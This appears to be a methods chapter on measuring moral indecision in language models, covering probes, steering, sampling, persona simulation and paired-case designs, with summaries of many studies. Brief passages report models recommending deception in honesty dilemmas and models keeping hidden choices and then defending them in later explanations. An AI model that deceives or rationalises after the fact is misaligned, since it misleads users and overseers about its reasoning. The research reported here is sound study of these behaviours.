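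Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, studied dilemmas in which being honest means giving something up, such as losing a raise by giving a teammate credit for their work. Reasoning made most models more likely to recommend honesty. Their chains of thought often read like balanced lists of pros and cons, yet the models gave their final recommendation a probability above 0.9. Gemini 3 Flash was also given chains of thought from Gemma 3 27B, cut off before they revealed the decision, and asked to predict how they would end. It identified about 97 percent of the chains that ended in honesty and 53 percent of those that ended in deception.

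Gemini predicted deception for about half of the deceptive chains and only about 3 percent of the honest ones. The researchers describe the figure for deceptive chains as no better than chance, but a reader who was guessing would have predicted deception for about half of the honest chains too. So about half of the deceptive chains contained clear signs of the decision. In the other half, the model became nearly certain without an argument that a reader could recognise as leading to that decision.

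Yuan and colleagues also forced an answer after every sentence and found that telling a model to reason could move it towards honesty before it had written any reasoning. The forced answer in the first column of the table should therefore come from the same prompt as the full chains, or the comparison will mix the effect of the instruction with that of the reasoning.

Chains of thought can converge on the same answer even when the model has weighed the reasons badly. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) gave models an incentive to break a norm, such as a bonus for falsifying a hospital's waiting times. Two models, OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, broke the norm less often after reasoning about the stakes than after an equally long task with no moral content, so the content of the reasoning mattered, not just its length. But reasoning still moved OLMo-3 towards following a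 written rule when doing so would harm someone who wasn't present. Ten chains that all end in refusal could likewise mean that the model is deferring to a rule against killing and giving little weight to the mother's pain.

For the case in the last row of the table, an experimenter can look for where the chains diverge. One way is to sample many continuations from the opening paragraphs of two chains, one that begins with mercy and one that begins with the rule against killing. Suppose the model is equally likely to begin either way, and 90 percent of the first set end in assistance and 90 percent of the second in refusal. The total entropy of the verdict is then 1 bit, of which 0.53 bits come from the difference between the openings. The randomly drawn opening has a large effect on the verdict, so near-certainty at the end of each chain is not evidence that the model has resolved the conflict.

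## Looking for moral conflict inside the model

The measures described so far all rely on what the model writes or is about to write. Anyone who runs an open model can also read its internal activations, the numbers it computes between the prompt and the answer. A probe trained on these numbers might detect conflicting considerations even in a model that gives the same verdict every time, and its reading doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself.

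### Training a linear probe

A model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, or vector, for every token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each vector contains 4,096 numbers. Training and testing a probe takes four steps:

1. Collect texts with known labels, such as clear and contested dilemmas.
2. Run each text through the model and save the vector from one layer, either for the last token or averaged over all tokens.
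3. Fit a weight to each number so that the weighted sum predicts the label.
4. Test the probe on texts that played no part in the fitting.

For two labels, the probe is usually a logistic regression:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the vector, w holds the weights, b is a constant, and σ converts log-odds into a probability, as before. The weights define a direction in the vector space, and the probe measures how far a text's vector lies along it.

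The fourth step is essential because a probe with thousands of weights can fit almost any labels on a few dozen texts, even random ones. Choosing the layer with the best test score also inflates the result. On eight test texts, guessing gets at least six right 14 percent of the time, and a model with 16 layers gives 16 chances to get such a score by luck. Even high accuracy that isn't due to chance shows only that the information can be read from the activations, not that the model uses it.

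### Verdict, ambiguity and conflict

A probe learns whatever separates the labelled groups, so the meaning of its reading depends on the labels. Three targets are easy to confuse.

| Target | Label used in training | Reading in the mother's case, if the model always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The model's own answer | Refuse |
| Ambiguity of the case | How much people disagree | High |
| Conflict between considerations | Whether the reasons in the text oppose each other | High, if the model registers both mercy and the rule against killing |

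*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) gives a non-moral example of the second target. It uses a model's activations to predict the entropy of people's answers to multiple-choice questions. A moral version could perfectly predict how much people's answers vary even if the model itself were not uncertain.

The problems that are hard for people can differ from those that are hard for a model. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), probes on competition mathematics problems predicted difficulty for people with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the models' own success rates with correlations of only 0.40 to 0.64. The correlations with success rates fell as one model, GPT-OSS, reasoned more.

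"Ambiguity" can also mean missing information. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise factual questions that lacked context such as a time or place, with 91 to 97 percent accuracy in three models. In the mother's case, such a probe might respond to the missing prognosis, but supplying the prognosis wouldn't remove the moral conflict.

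### A score for conflict between frameworks

*Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure moral conflict. It uses scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark to train separate probes for deontology (judging by rules), utilitarianism (judging by consequences), virtue, justice and commonsense morality. The six models it studies have 4 to 72 billion parameters and come from the Mistral, Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma families.

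In Llama-3.3-70B, the virtue probe reached about 95 percent accuracy and the utilitarian probe 84 percent. Probes did much worse on scenarios from frameworks they weren't trained on. The deontology probe got 67 percent on virtue, and the commonsense probe got 51 percent on justice, about the same as guessing. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models don't reduce ethics to a single scale from good to bad. But the task also differs between frameworks, such as judging which of two events is preferable or whether a behaviour shows a certain trait, and a probe could fail to transfer for that reason alone.

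The conflict score uses the deontology and utilitarian probes:

C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u), where c = 2|p − 0.5|

Here p_d and p_u are the two probes' probabilities, and c is each probe's confidence. If p_d is 0.95 and p_u is 0.10, the disagreement is 0.85 and the confidences are 0.90 and 0.80, so the score is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. If p_u is 0.45 instead, its confidence is 0.10 and the score falls to 0.05. Probes that agree can still score higher than probes that weakly disagree. For example, probabilities of 0.95 and 0.70 give a score of 0.10, while 0.60 and 0.30 give 0.06.

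The researchers tested whether the conflict score predicted inconsistent answers. They sampled ten replies each to scenarios from the top and bottom quarters of the scores, at a temperature of 1.2, and computed the entropy of the choices. They report correlations for three of the six models.

| Model | Correlation of conflict score with verdict entropy | 95% interval | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
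| Mistral-7B | 0.36 | 0.12 to 0.56 | 62 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.29 | 0.16 to 0.41 | 200 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.32 | 0.07 to 0.53 | 62 |

These correlations account for 8 to 13 percent of the variation in entropy, and leaving out the middle half of the scores probably made the correlations larger. The paper says the number of scenarios fell from 200 to 62 because some replies had no valid choice, but it puts such replies at under 5 percent, or fewer than 100 of 2,000. Even if each of them removed a different scenario, at least 100 scenarios should have remained.

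A deeper problem is that the two probabilities measure different things. The labels in the utilitarian training data record whether option A is the more pleasant of two scenarios, while the deontology prompts are about whether a scenario should occur. Swapping the options in the first example should raise p_u from 0.10 to about 0.90. If p_d stayed at 0.95, the conflict score would then fall from 0.68 to 0.04, even though the moral content was the same.

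Xu and colleagues added further checks to the paper after submitting it. The probes' readings of the original scenarios correlated only weakly with their readings of paraphrases, so the probes were partly responding to the benchmark's wording. They also tried steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. Steering along the probes' directions changed whether the model preferred A or B but didn't make its ethical answers more accurate. One would expect this if the utilitarian probe mainly reads the position of the better option.

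They also warn that they had not controlled for difficulty. Hard scenarios could make the probes disagree and the verdicts vary, without either causing the other. A partial correlation estimates what remains once difficulty (D) is held constant:

r(C, H given D) = (r_CH − r_CD r_HD) / √((1 − r_CD²)(1 − r_HD²))

Here H is the verdict entropy. If difficulty had a correlation of 0.60 with the conflict score and 0.55 with H, Mistral's correlation of 0.36 would shrink to about 0.04.

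A follow-up suggests that a direction named after an ethical framework may have little to do with that framework in particular. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, recorded activations under an instruction to apply Kantian deontology or act utilitarianism and subtracted those under a neutral instruction. They used the resulting vectors to steer three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Written instructions moved the answers toward the framework they named and away from the other, but the two vectors had nearly the same effect and sometimes produced identical text. Only 5 to 8 percent of each vector's squared length was specific to its framework. The shared part resembled the effect of asking for some ethical framework without naming one.

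These vectors came from instructions, not labelled scenarios, so the result doesn't directly refute the earlier probe findings. But it shows why a probe for one framework should be compared with a probe built the same way for its rival.

### Directions for dilemmas

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) starts from six "moral foundations" proposed by psychologists: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In small OLMo models, one probe per foundation learned to separate moral sentences from matched neutral ones. Another 15 probes did the same for dilemmas that set two foundations against each other. In one dilemma, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours of agony.

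Each probe's weights, scaled to a length of 1, give a direction. Any two foundation directions define a plane, and the overlap of a dilemma direction with that plane is

S = (length of the dilemma direction's projection onto the plane)²

S is 1 if the direction lies in the plane and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. S averaged 0.118 in OLMo-2 1B for the plane of the dilemma's two foundations and 0.044 for planes of unrelated foundations. The dilemma directions therefore carry some information about which foundations are involved, but about 88 percent of their squared length lies outside the plane. The two foundations contributed almost equally. Reblitz-Richardson concludes from this that the model represents "moral tension itself, not a pre-resolved judgment".

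The evidence doesn't establish that, because the probes contrast dilemmas with neutral sentences. Their directions therefore reflect everything that separates the two, including moral subject matter, emotional language and storytelling. The paper attributes part of the 88 percent to the style of the text. Estimation error could explain some more, since each dilemma direction comes from only 16 training pairs. Directions passed the stability test with an average cosine of just over 0.7 between the original and its re-estimates, which means the two shared only about half of their squared length.

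A balance between the foundations isn't evidence that a model considers the question open, either. The nurse's story involves both care and authority, even if a model firmly sides with the nurse. The geometric analysis doesn't include the models' verdicts, and some other direction could encode a settled verdict.

A better test would keep both considerations and change only whether they conflict. Care and authority both support giving the painkiller if protocol requires it, but they conflict if protocol forbids it. A probe trained to distinguish these versions could not succeed by recognising the topic. It should also work on conflicts between foundations that were absent from its training.

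### Moral content, evaluation or the word "morally"

A component that changes a model's moral answers may not be specifically moral. It could respond to moral content, to judgments by any kind of norm, or to the word "morally". *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) tested these three explanations in 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

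The study used 227 pairs of short phrases, which five annotators checked. Some pairs are moral, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others concern prudence, manners, taste or evidence, such as greeting or avoiding the host at a party, and some only describe things, such as a good or bad harvest. The models completed each phrase with and without the word "morally".

The researchers first looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They copied each head's output from a run on the better phrase into a run on the worse one and measured how much the answer changed. In each model, they focused on ten heads that had stood out on an earlier set of moral pairs. These heads' share of the total effect was about the same for moral pairs as for pairs about other norms, with a ratio of 1.00 when "morally" was present and 0.90 when it was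 absent. Without that word, the share was also about the same for pairs about luck, such as winning or losing a raffle, which involve no conduct to judge. The heads therefore seem to be used for evaluation in general.

The second part of the study used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a model's activations as a sum of a few learned patterns called features. The features that had seemed moral mostly responded to the word "morally". When a plain description, such as a phrase about a harvest, ended with that word, they were 70 to 99 percent as active as they were for moral phrases. Without the word, they were nearly inactive.

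The ten heads' output also contained information about moral content, which a linear classifier could use to identify which of the five kinds of norm a phrase concerned with 83 percent accuracy, compared with 20 percent for guessing. In seven of eight smaller models, removing a direction associated with moral words weakened moral verdicts by 2 to 11 percent and weakened other verdicts less or not at all. All three kinds of signal can therefore exist in one model, and an accurate "moral" probe could be detecting any of them. The study used pairs in which one option was clearly better, so whether moral conflict has its own signal remains an open question.

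### Controls for an ambiguity probe

**Paraphrases.** An earlier paper, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, found that probe accuracy partly reflects how easily single words separate the two groups. Its harder moral pairs keep the action and change a milder word, such as lying to parents to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother. A classifier that used only the words, with no access to the model, still got 63 percent right. An ambiguity probe should beat such a classifier on sentence patterns that weren't in the training data. All paraphrases of a dilemma should go together into either the training set or the test set, and the probe should give them similar readings.

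**Non-moral dilemmas.** The probe also needs hard choices with no moral stakes, such as choosing between a better-paid job and one with a shorter commute, and easy choices of the same kind. These invented readings show what the comparison can reveal.

| What the probe detects | Clear moral case | Contested moral case | Clear non-moral case | Contested non-moral case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral conflict | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
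| Any hard choice | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| A moral topic | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Without the last two columns, the first two probes look identical. A probe that detects any hard choice could still help measure indecision, but it wouldn't be evidence of a specifically moral conflict.

**Difficulty.** Clear and contested cases should be similar in length, rare words and sentence complexity, or the analyst should adjust for the differences. The analyst should also check whether the probe adds information beyond the entropy of the answer token. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) ran this check on a difficulty probe, controlling for prompt length and topic, and found that it did. For moral questions, the analyst should report results both with and without adjusting for entropy, because if moral conflict raises the entropy, the adjustment removes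 part of the effect under study.

**New datasets.** *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) builds its directions from short vignettes and tests them on human-labelled Reddit posts. Researchers could similarly test a probe trained on MoralChoice on posts from r/AmItheAsshole.

**Intervention.** Steering can help distinguish an ambiguity direction from a verdict direction if the test includes cases that lean each way. Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of the time in one case and 10 percent in another. Strengthening ambiguity should move both rates closer to 50 percent, for example to 70 and 30 percent. Pushing the verdict towards refusal, by the same log-odds in both cases, could instead raise the rates to 97 and 30 percent. The second case rises from 10 to 30 percent either way, so testing it alone wouldn't distinguish the two directions.

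Noise can also push verdicts towards an even split, as dropout might, so the experiment needs random vectors of the same length for comparison. How the steering vector is built also matters. Zhang and colleagues steered models from answering ambiguous questions towards abstaining. But they built the vector by contrasting ambiguous questions that the model had declined to answer with clear ones it had answered, and they added text to each prompt to reinforce that style of response. The vector may therefore have represented abstaining more than recognising ambiguity.

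### Conflict inside a decided model

Suppose a probe passes all these tests and shows strong conflict in the mother's case, yet the model refuses in all 200 runs. The model isn't undecided in the sense used here, because something settles its answer every time. But the probe's reading could still mean that the model registers considerations on both sides.

A probe could also detect information that the model holds but doesn't use. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) inserted wrong intermediate results into multi-step arithmetic problems. In all five model set-ups, a probe scored a corrupted problem higher than a clean one more than 98 percent of the time, but its scores were almost useless for predicting which corrupted problems would end in a wrong answer.

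Changing the moral facts, as in the earlier test for a fixed response to a topic, can help separate these possibilities. If mercy counts but the rule against killing outweighs it, strengthening the reasons for mercy should eventually change the verdict, and sooner in cases where the probe shows more conflict. If the response is fixed, the probe's reading may change with the facts while the verdict stays the same. If removing the conflict direction changes neither the verdict probabilities nor the stated reasons, the model probably isn't using the information about conflict, at least in the form the probe reads.

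Xu and colleagues suggest that heavy training may keep a conflict from showing in a model's output without resolving it. They point to the weaker correlation in Llama-3.3-70B (0.32) than in Mistral-7B (0.36), but these values are far too close, given their wide intervals, to show a difference. A better test would compare the same model before and after preference training, using a new probe for each version, and check whether conflict readings stay high while verdict entropy falls.

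When a model reasons before answering, it also matters when the experimenter takes the reading. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had models reason in four steps, and a second model divided 100 points among five ethical frameworks at each step. The leading framework changed from one step to the next 55 to 58 percent of the time. These changes are weak evidence of conflict, because the leading framework often had only about 35 points and different frameworks can support the same verdict. Probes for the mix of frameworks worked best at layer 63 of 81 in Llama-3.3-70B and at layer 17 of 81 in Qwen2.5-72B, so experimenters have to choose the layer separately for each model.

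Researchers could read a conflict probe at the end of the prompt and again just before the verdict. A lower second reading would be consistent with the reasoning having resolved the conflict, provided the probe also works on the model's own reasoning text. A probe trained only on prompts could give a lower reading because the style of the text had changed.

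## Telling the model's own indecision from simulated human disagreement

Suppose a model refuses in 60 percent of its runs on the mother's case and assists in 40 percent, and an experimenter has ruled out chance, option order and formatting. The model may be undecided, because mercy and the rule against killing don't settle the question for it. Or it may be reproducing a population in which 60 percent of people would refuse, each of them perhaps certain. The verdict distribution is the same either way, but the difference matters to someone who wants advice. Another fact or argument could settle the question for an undecided model, while the advice from a model imitating a population depends on which member it happens to imitate.

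### Three readings of the same split

The case for imitation starts with pretraining, which trains a model to predict what people write. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a chatbot's output as role play in which the model never commits to one character. Many characters fit the conversation so far, and each new piece of text narrows the range. They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions, in which a person thinks of an object and sticks to it. When a model names its object at the end and the user regenerates the reply, the model sometimes names a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, because it had not chosen one at the start. A 60/40 split in the mother's case could likewise mean that 60 percent of the characters who fit the prompt would refuse.

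Asking a model afterwards whether it was torn won't reliably show whether it was undecided or simulating human disagreement. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a game with secret choices. When the context already contained a secret choice, the model gave that choice about 99.9 percent of the answer probability, so models can keep a hidden choice once one exists. When a model chose only when asked, its later explanations defended whichever choice it had made.

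The case for genuine indecision is strongest for models with instruction and preference training, because they are bad at reproducing a population's answers even when asked to. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer "A" with probability 0.7 and "B" with probability 0.3. It answered "A" in all 200 calls, although it gave the right proportions when asked to describe the distribution. They measure the mismatch by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. GPT-4o's answers score 0.3, where 0 is a perfect match.

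Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, found the same gap with real opinions. They asked five models to answer for groups such as Democrats or women. Some of the questions came from OpinionQA (Santurkar et al., 2023), a collection drawn from US opinion surveys. GPT-4's token probabilities were on average 0.55 away from the groups' actual answers, which is worse than guessing that every option is equally popular (0.36). The percentages it wrote out were only 0.23 away.

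Training after pretraining seems to widen the gap. Jang and colleagues compared base models, which have had only pretraining, with tuned versions in three families of small open models. The average distance was 0.19 to 0.20 for the base models and 0.34 to 0.54 for the tuned ones. A 60/40 split in a base model could therefore easily be imitation of human disagreement. Faithful imitation is a less obvious explanation for a split in a tuned model, though some of the spread from pretraining could survive tuning.

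A third view is that the distinction doesn't apply to models. Shanahan and colleagues hold that a base model has no authentic voice behind its characters, and no beliefs or preferences of its own. "The model's own indecision" would then refer to nothing. But they limit the argument to base models and leave open how well it holds after further training. Even without a self behind its output, a model is undecided in the sense used here if the considerations it responds to don't settle its verdict when it answers in its default role, with no persona in the prompt. An experimenter can test this hypothesis against the imitation hypothesis because the two predict different patterns when the model answers several questions in a row.

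### The paired-case test

The mother's case can be paired with one in which a dying father makes the same request of his son. The answer to both depends on whether mercy and the patient's own wish can override the rule against killing. In separate conversations, the model's answers split 50/50 on each case. The experimenter then asks about both cases together in each of 200 new conversations. These counts are invented.

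| Model | Assists in both | Assists in one | Refuses in both | Matching verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates one fully decided character per conversation | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| Decides afresh each time | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Imitates characters who lean 80/20 one way or the other | 68 | 64 | 68 | 68% |

Let q be the probability that a particular character assists, which is the same in both cases, and let p be the average of q over all the characters. Then:

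match rate = 1 − 2p(1 − p) + 2Var(q)

Without the last term, the formula gives the match rate expected by chance. Var(q) is 0 if every character has the same q, and p(1 − p) if every character is fully decided, so for a 60/40 split the match rate can range from 52 to 100 percent. With 200 conversations, the margin of error for a match rate near 50 percent is about 7 percentage points.

Dividing Var(q) by p(1 − p) gives the share of the variation that comes from differences between characters. In the table, this share is 1 for the fully decided characters, 0 for the model that decides afresh, and 0.36 for the characters who lean 80/20.

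Other researchers use the same reasoning for different purposes. Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, treat a respondent as a hidden source of answers. Each answer reduces the uncertainty about the respondent, and after very many answers only the respondent's own randomness remains. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, put a possible continuation of a text into the prompt and then repeat the text. They expect a model to copy the continuation more readily if it lacks knowledge than if the text could continue in many ways. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) trains a model to predict one answer to a question while it can see another, independent answer. Seeing that answer improves the prediction only if there is something the model doesn't know.

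Most people give the same answer when asked a question twice, so a good imitation of a population should produce many matching pairs of answers. Results for single questions can't show whether it does. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) points out that simulated questionnaires can look accurate on each question and still combine the answers in misleading ways.

In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave models the age, party and other characteristics of real survey respondents to simulate their answers. In two open models, answers on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 3.2 times as strongly correlated as in the human data. The usual remedies, such as a higher temperature, weakened those correlations by making each simulated person less consistent. On one survey that people had answered twice, ten days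 apart, these remedies left a Qwen model's simulated respondents only 33 to 59 percent as reliable as the real ones.

A high match rate on the paired cases could therefore come from a stereotype instead of a shared principle. The test needs a control pair whose cases involve different principles, such as the mother's case and a question about reporting a colleague's expenses fraud. If the verdicts on that pair are just as closely related, a shared principle doesn't explain the high match rate.

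### When the earlier verdict affects the next one

An undecided model could also match its earlier verdict only because that verdict is in its context. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured this influence in 22 open models with 3,600 pairs of questions, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. He inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's own answer to one question and recorded how its answer to the other changed. In 21 of the models, switching the inserted word changed the probability of "yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. In the smallest Qwen3 model, the probability changed by 71 points.

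A 20-point shift would be enough to distort the paired-case test. If a model assists in the father's case with probability 0.6 after assisting in the mother's and 0.4 after refusing, its verdicts match 60 percent of the time, although no stable character produces them. An earlier answer can also push the next one in the opposite direction. When a prompt told one Qwen model to answer as a survey respondent, the inserted answer pulled the next one in the same direction in only 12 percent of pairs, compared with 81 percent under an ordinary assistant prompt. A mixture of characters could therefore produce a match rate near 50 percent if the model also tends to move away from its earlier answer.

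Hiding the earlier verdict gives a useful baseline. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 3 12B answer questions about the latitudes of cities and then reconsider, often after advice from a fictitious second model. Gemma changed 13.1 percent of its answers when the prompt showed them and 32.5 percent when the prompt replaced them with "xx". Without advice, it never changed an answer that the prompt showed.

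But hiding the verdict also removes any imitated character. Apart from rounding, a model's probabilities depend only on the preceding text. If "xx" replaces the verdict in every run, the next verdict can't depend on the original answer, whether through an imitated character or a tendency to stay consistent. The comparison therefore shows how much the visible verdict matters, but not which of these explains its effect.

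Two changes to the test help more. The first is to reverse the answer words in half the conversations, for example by asking whether the daughter should assist and whether the son should refuse. Applying one principle to both cases then requires a "yes" and a "no", so a habit of repeating the same word lowers the match rate. The second is to add a control pair that has the same answer words but no shared principle, which shows how much one answer influences the other.

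The other change is to keep each verdict out of sight of the other:

1. Ask the model to describe a person who will answer some moral questions, without mentioning any verdict or view on assisted dying.
2. Copy the description into two new conversations.
3. Ask about the mother in one and the father in the other.
4. Repeat with 200 new descriptions and compare the match rate with chance.

Neither conversation contains the other's verdict, so a match rate above chance must come from the description. But asking for a description invites role play, so the test shows that the model can imitate decided characters, not that it does so by default. Bang and colleagues' two open models also answered each question separately. GPT-6.1 Sol showed an even stronger correlation between unrelated issues, 4.6 times the human level. However, it answered all of a persona's questions in one call, so part of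 the correlation could come from earlier answers influencing later ones.

In the ordinary version of the test, a low match rate is more informative than a high one. Independent verdicts are hard to explain if the model is simulating people who have already made up their minds, provided the control pairs show no tendency to move away from earlier answers. Matching verdicts could come from simulating such people, but they could also come from an undecided model that settles one case and then decides a similar case the same way, as a reasonable person would.

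### Variation within and between personas

*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* measures both kinds of variation directly. The researchers gave 15 models 100 persona descriptions and had each model answer the 30 items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire as each persona, ten times per item, at a temperature of 0.1. Each answer is a rating from 0 to 5 of how relevant the persona finds a consideration or how much it agrees with a statement.

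Each persona rates each item several times, and the standard deviation of those ratings measures how much the persona's answers vary on that item. Robustness (R) is 1 divided by the average of these standard deviations, so it is high when each persona is consistent. Susceptibility (S) is the standard deviation of the personas' mean ratings on an item, averaged over the items, so it is high when the personas differ from one another.

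| Model | R | Average spread within a persona (1/R) | Spread between personas (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.31 | 0.70 |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the spread between personas was about 80 times the spread within them, so each persona almost always repeated its own rating. For DeepSeek V3, the ratio was only about 2. Model family accounted for 96 percent of the variation in robustness (on a logarithmic scale), while the most susceptible model was only 1.6 times as susceptible as the least. The researchers infer that robustness comes mainly from training after pretraining, and susceptibility mainly from pretraining. The family pattern fits that explanation, but developers also differ in how they run their models, which could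 affect how repeatable the answers are.

The low temperature makes the personas look more decided than they would at a temperature of 1. The researchers calculated temperature curves for five OpenAI models and checked them against 50 repeated samples. Robustness fell quickly as the temperature rose, whereas susceptibility changed only moderately. The balance between the two kinds of variation therefore depends on the decoding settings, and a study of indecision should measure it at a temperature of 1.

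The study also ran the questionnaire without a persona, and those runs could provide a further test. Variances add, so a model that picked a new character from DeepSeek V3's set on every run would have a total spread of about √(0.31² + 0.70²) = 0.77. A run-to-run spread near 0.77 in the ratings without a persona would suggest a mixture of characters, while one near 0.31 would suggest a single character with some uncertainty. The comparison is rough because the figures are averages over items and the 100 personas may not resemble the characters a model would play by default.

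### What is right, what people do and what the model would do

If a model's verdicts reproduced human behaviour, its own decisions should match its predictions about people. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) compares the two. In each scenario, someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary. The researchers used four levels of severity for the crime and four levels of closeness between witness and culprit, from stranger to family member. They asked six models, in separate prompts, "Is it right to report it?", "Do people report it?" and "Do you report it?"

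The models answered that reporting was right in most conditions, with a median rate above 90 percent for every model. They chose to report more than 90 percent of the time on average, but predicted that people would report only about half the time. When the culprit was a best friend who had broken into a home, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting was right but that people wouldn't do it, and it mentioned loyalty only in its answer about people.

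A pilot with four annotators and 80 scenarios suggests the predictions were reasonable, since the models' reporting rates rose and fell with the annotators' answers. The details are less reliable because the paper's text and appendix give different average errors for these predictions (23 and 25 percentage points) and differ on whether each prompt ran three times or once. DeepSeek V3.1 also gave no valid answer to 18 percent of the questions about its own decision.

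The gap is evidence against the simplest form of the imitation hypothesis, in which models decide by drawing from their own predictions of human behaviour. The models could still be reproducing what people say is right, since people often approve of conduct that they wouldn't manage themselves. Testing that would take a fourth question, such as "What share of people think it is right to report it?"

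The predicted rate of about one half is an average of yes-or-no answers over many conditions, not a forecast that half of all people would report. A model could produce this average by confidently predicting that people report serious crimes by strangers and overlook minor ones by relatives. The models themselves nearly always chose to report, so their answers to these scenarios show little indecision to explain.

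The pattern was weaker in four versions of OLMo, an open model. In two of them, the model's own decision fell well between its moral judgment and its prediction of what people would do. One of these judged reporting right 84 percent of the time, chose to report 53 percent of the time and predicted that people would report 11 percent of the time. Another version predicted that people would report more often (75 percent) than it judged reporting right (58 percent). Researchers therefore need to ask the three questions again for each new model.

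### Why matching human vote shares isn't enough

A match with human vote shares isn't sufficient evidence of indecision, because a model can produce the same shares without weighing any reasons. Some training methods aim for such a match. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) trains a model to state a confidence that reflects how far human annotators agreed. If such a model gives a confidence near one half, that number reflects division among people, and the model could still choose the same label on every run. Noise can also produce a match, because a model with no moral leaning splits 50/50 and people are evenly divided on some questions.

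A model's own indecision also need not match human disagreement. A model could be torn between two considerations when 90 percent of people choose the same option, perhaps because most people overlook one of the two. *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) found that many entropy measures tracked human uncertainty well, although models and people rarely chose the same answer or ranked the answers in the same order. Two sets of answers can be equally spread but favor different options. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with shares of 0.2 and 0.8, which have the same variance but opposite majorities.

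A more direct test changes a reason that should affect the model's verdict and its prediction about people differently. In the charity example, the experimenter could add that all the families who received the promise have since died. Suppose the model's prediction of how many people would still choose the repairs falls from 60 to 30 percent, while its own rate of choosing them stays at 60 percent. Its verdicts then aren't following its stated view of the population. They could still follow a population that the model describes inaccurately, since Jang and colleagues showed how far a model's description of a distribution can differ from its answers.

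## Comparing the measures on the same questions

Two measures of a model's indecision can disagree because one is noisy, because they capture different things, or because they were taken under different conditions. To tell these explanations apart, researchers must take every measure on the same cases, in the same question forms, and from the same version of the model.

Few researchers have compared measures of uncertainty on the same moral questions, and no published study appears to have used all the main measures together. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva came closest. Using the same stories, they collected repeated verdicts, checked whether edits flipped the verdict, and counted hedging words. *Beyond Sycophancy* measured answer probabilities on 78 dilemmas and reworded a sample of the dilemmas. Most direct comparisons of measures use factual questions.

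### A design for moral questions

Suppose an experimenter has 30 clear cases and 90 contested ones, which vary in how strong the reasons are on each side. Two wordings and two option orders make four forms of each case. For an open model that answers directly, the measurements could look like this:

| Measure | Calls per case | How to split them into halves |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | 4, one per form | One wording in each half |
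| Sampled verdicts | 80, 20 per form | Ten runs per form in each half |
| Stated confidence | 8, two per form | One rating per form in each half |
| Sampled verdicts with an "undecided" option | 40, ten per form | Five runs per form in each half |
| Sampled verdicts after an irrelevant edit | 40, ten per form | Five runs per form in each half |

That makes 172 calls per case and 20,640 for the whole set, though most replies are a single letter. The experimenter should run them in random order over a few days, so that a change to the model doesn't affect one measure more than another. Each measure also needs its own runs, because an odd verdict counted in two measures makes them agree by accident.

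Rank correlations suit this comparison better than ordinary ones because they use only the order of the cases. It doesn't matter, then, that entropy changes little near an even split or that a model's confidence ratings cluster at 90 and 95.

### Reliability limits the correlation

To estimate a measure's reliability, the experimenter calculates it separately from each half of the data and correlates the two sets of values across cases. Each half contains only half the data, so this correlation, r, is too low for the full measure. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects it:

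R = 2r / (1 + r)

A correlation of 0.43 between halves gives a reliability of 0.60, and 0.54 gives 0.70. Averaging the results over many random splits keeps the estimate from depending on any one split.

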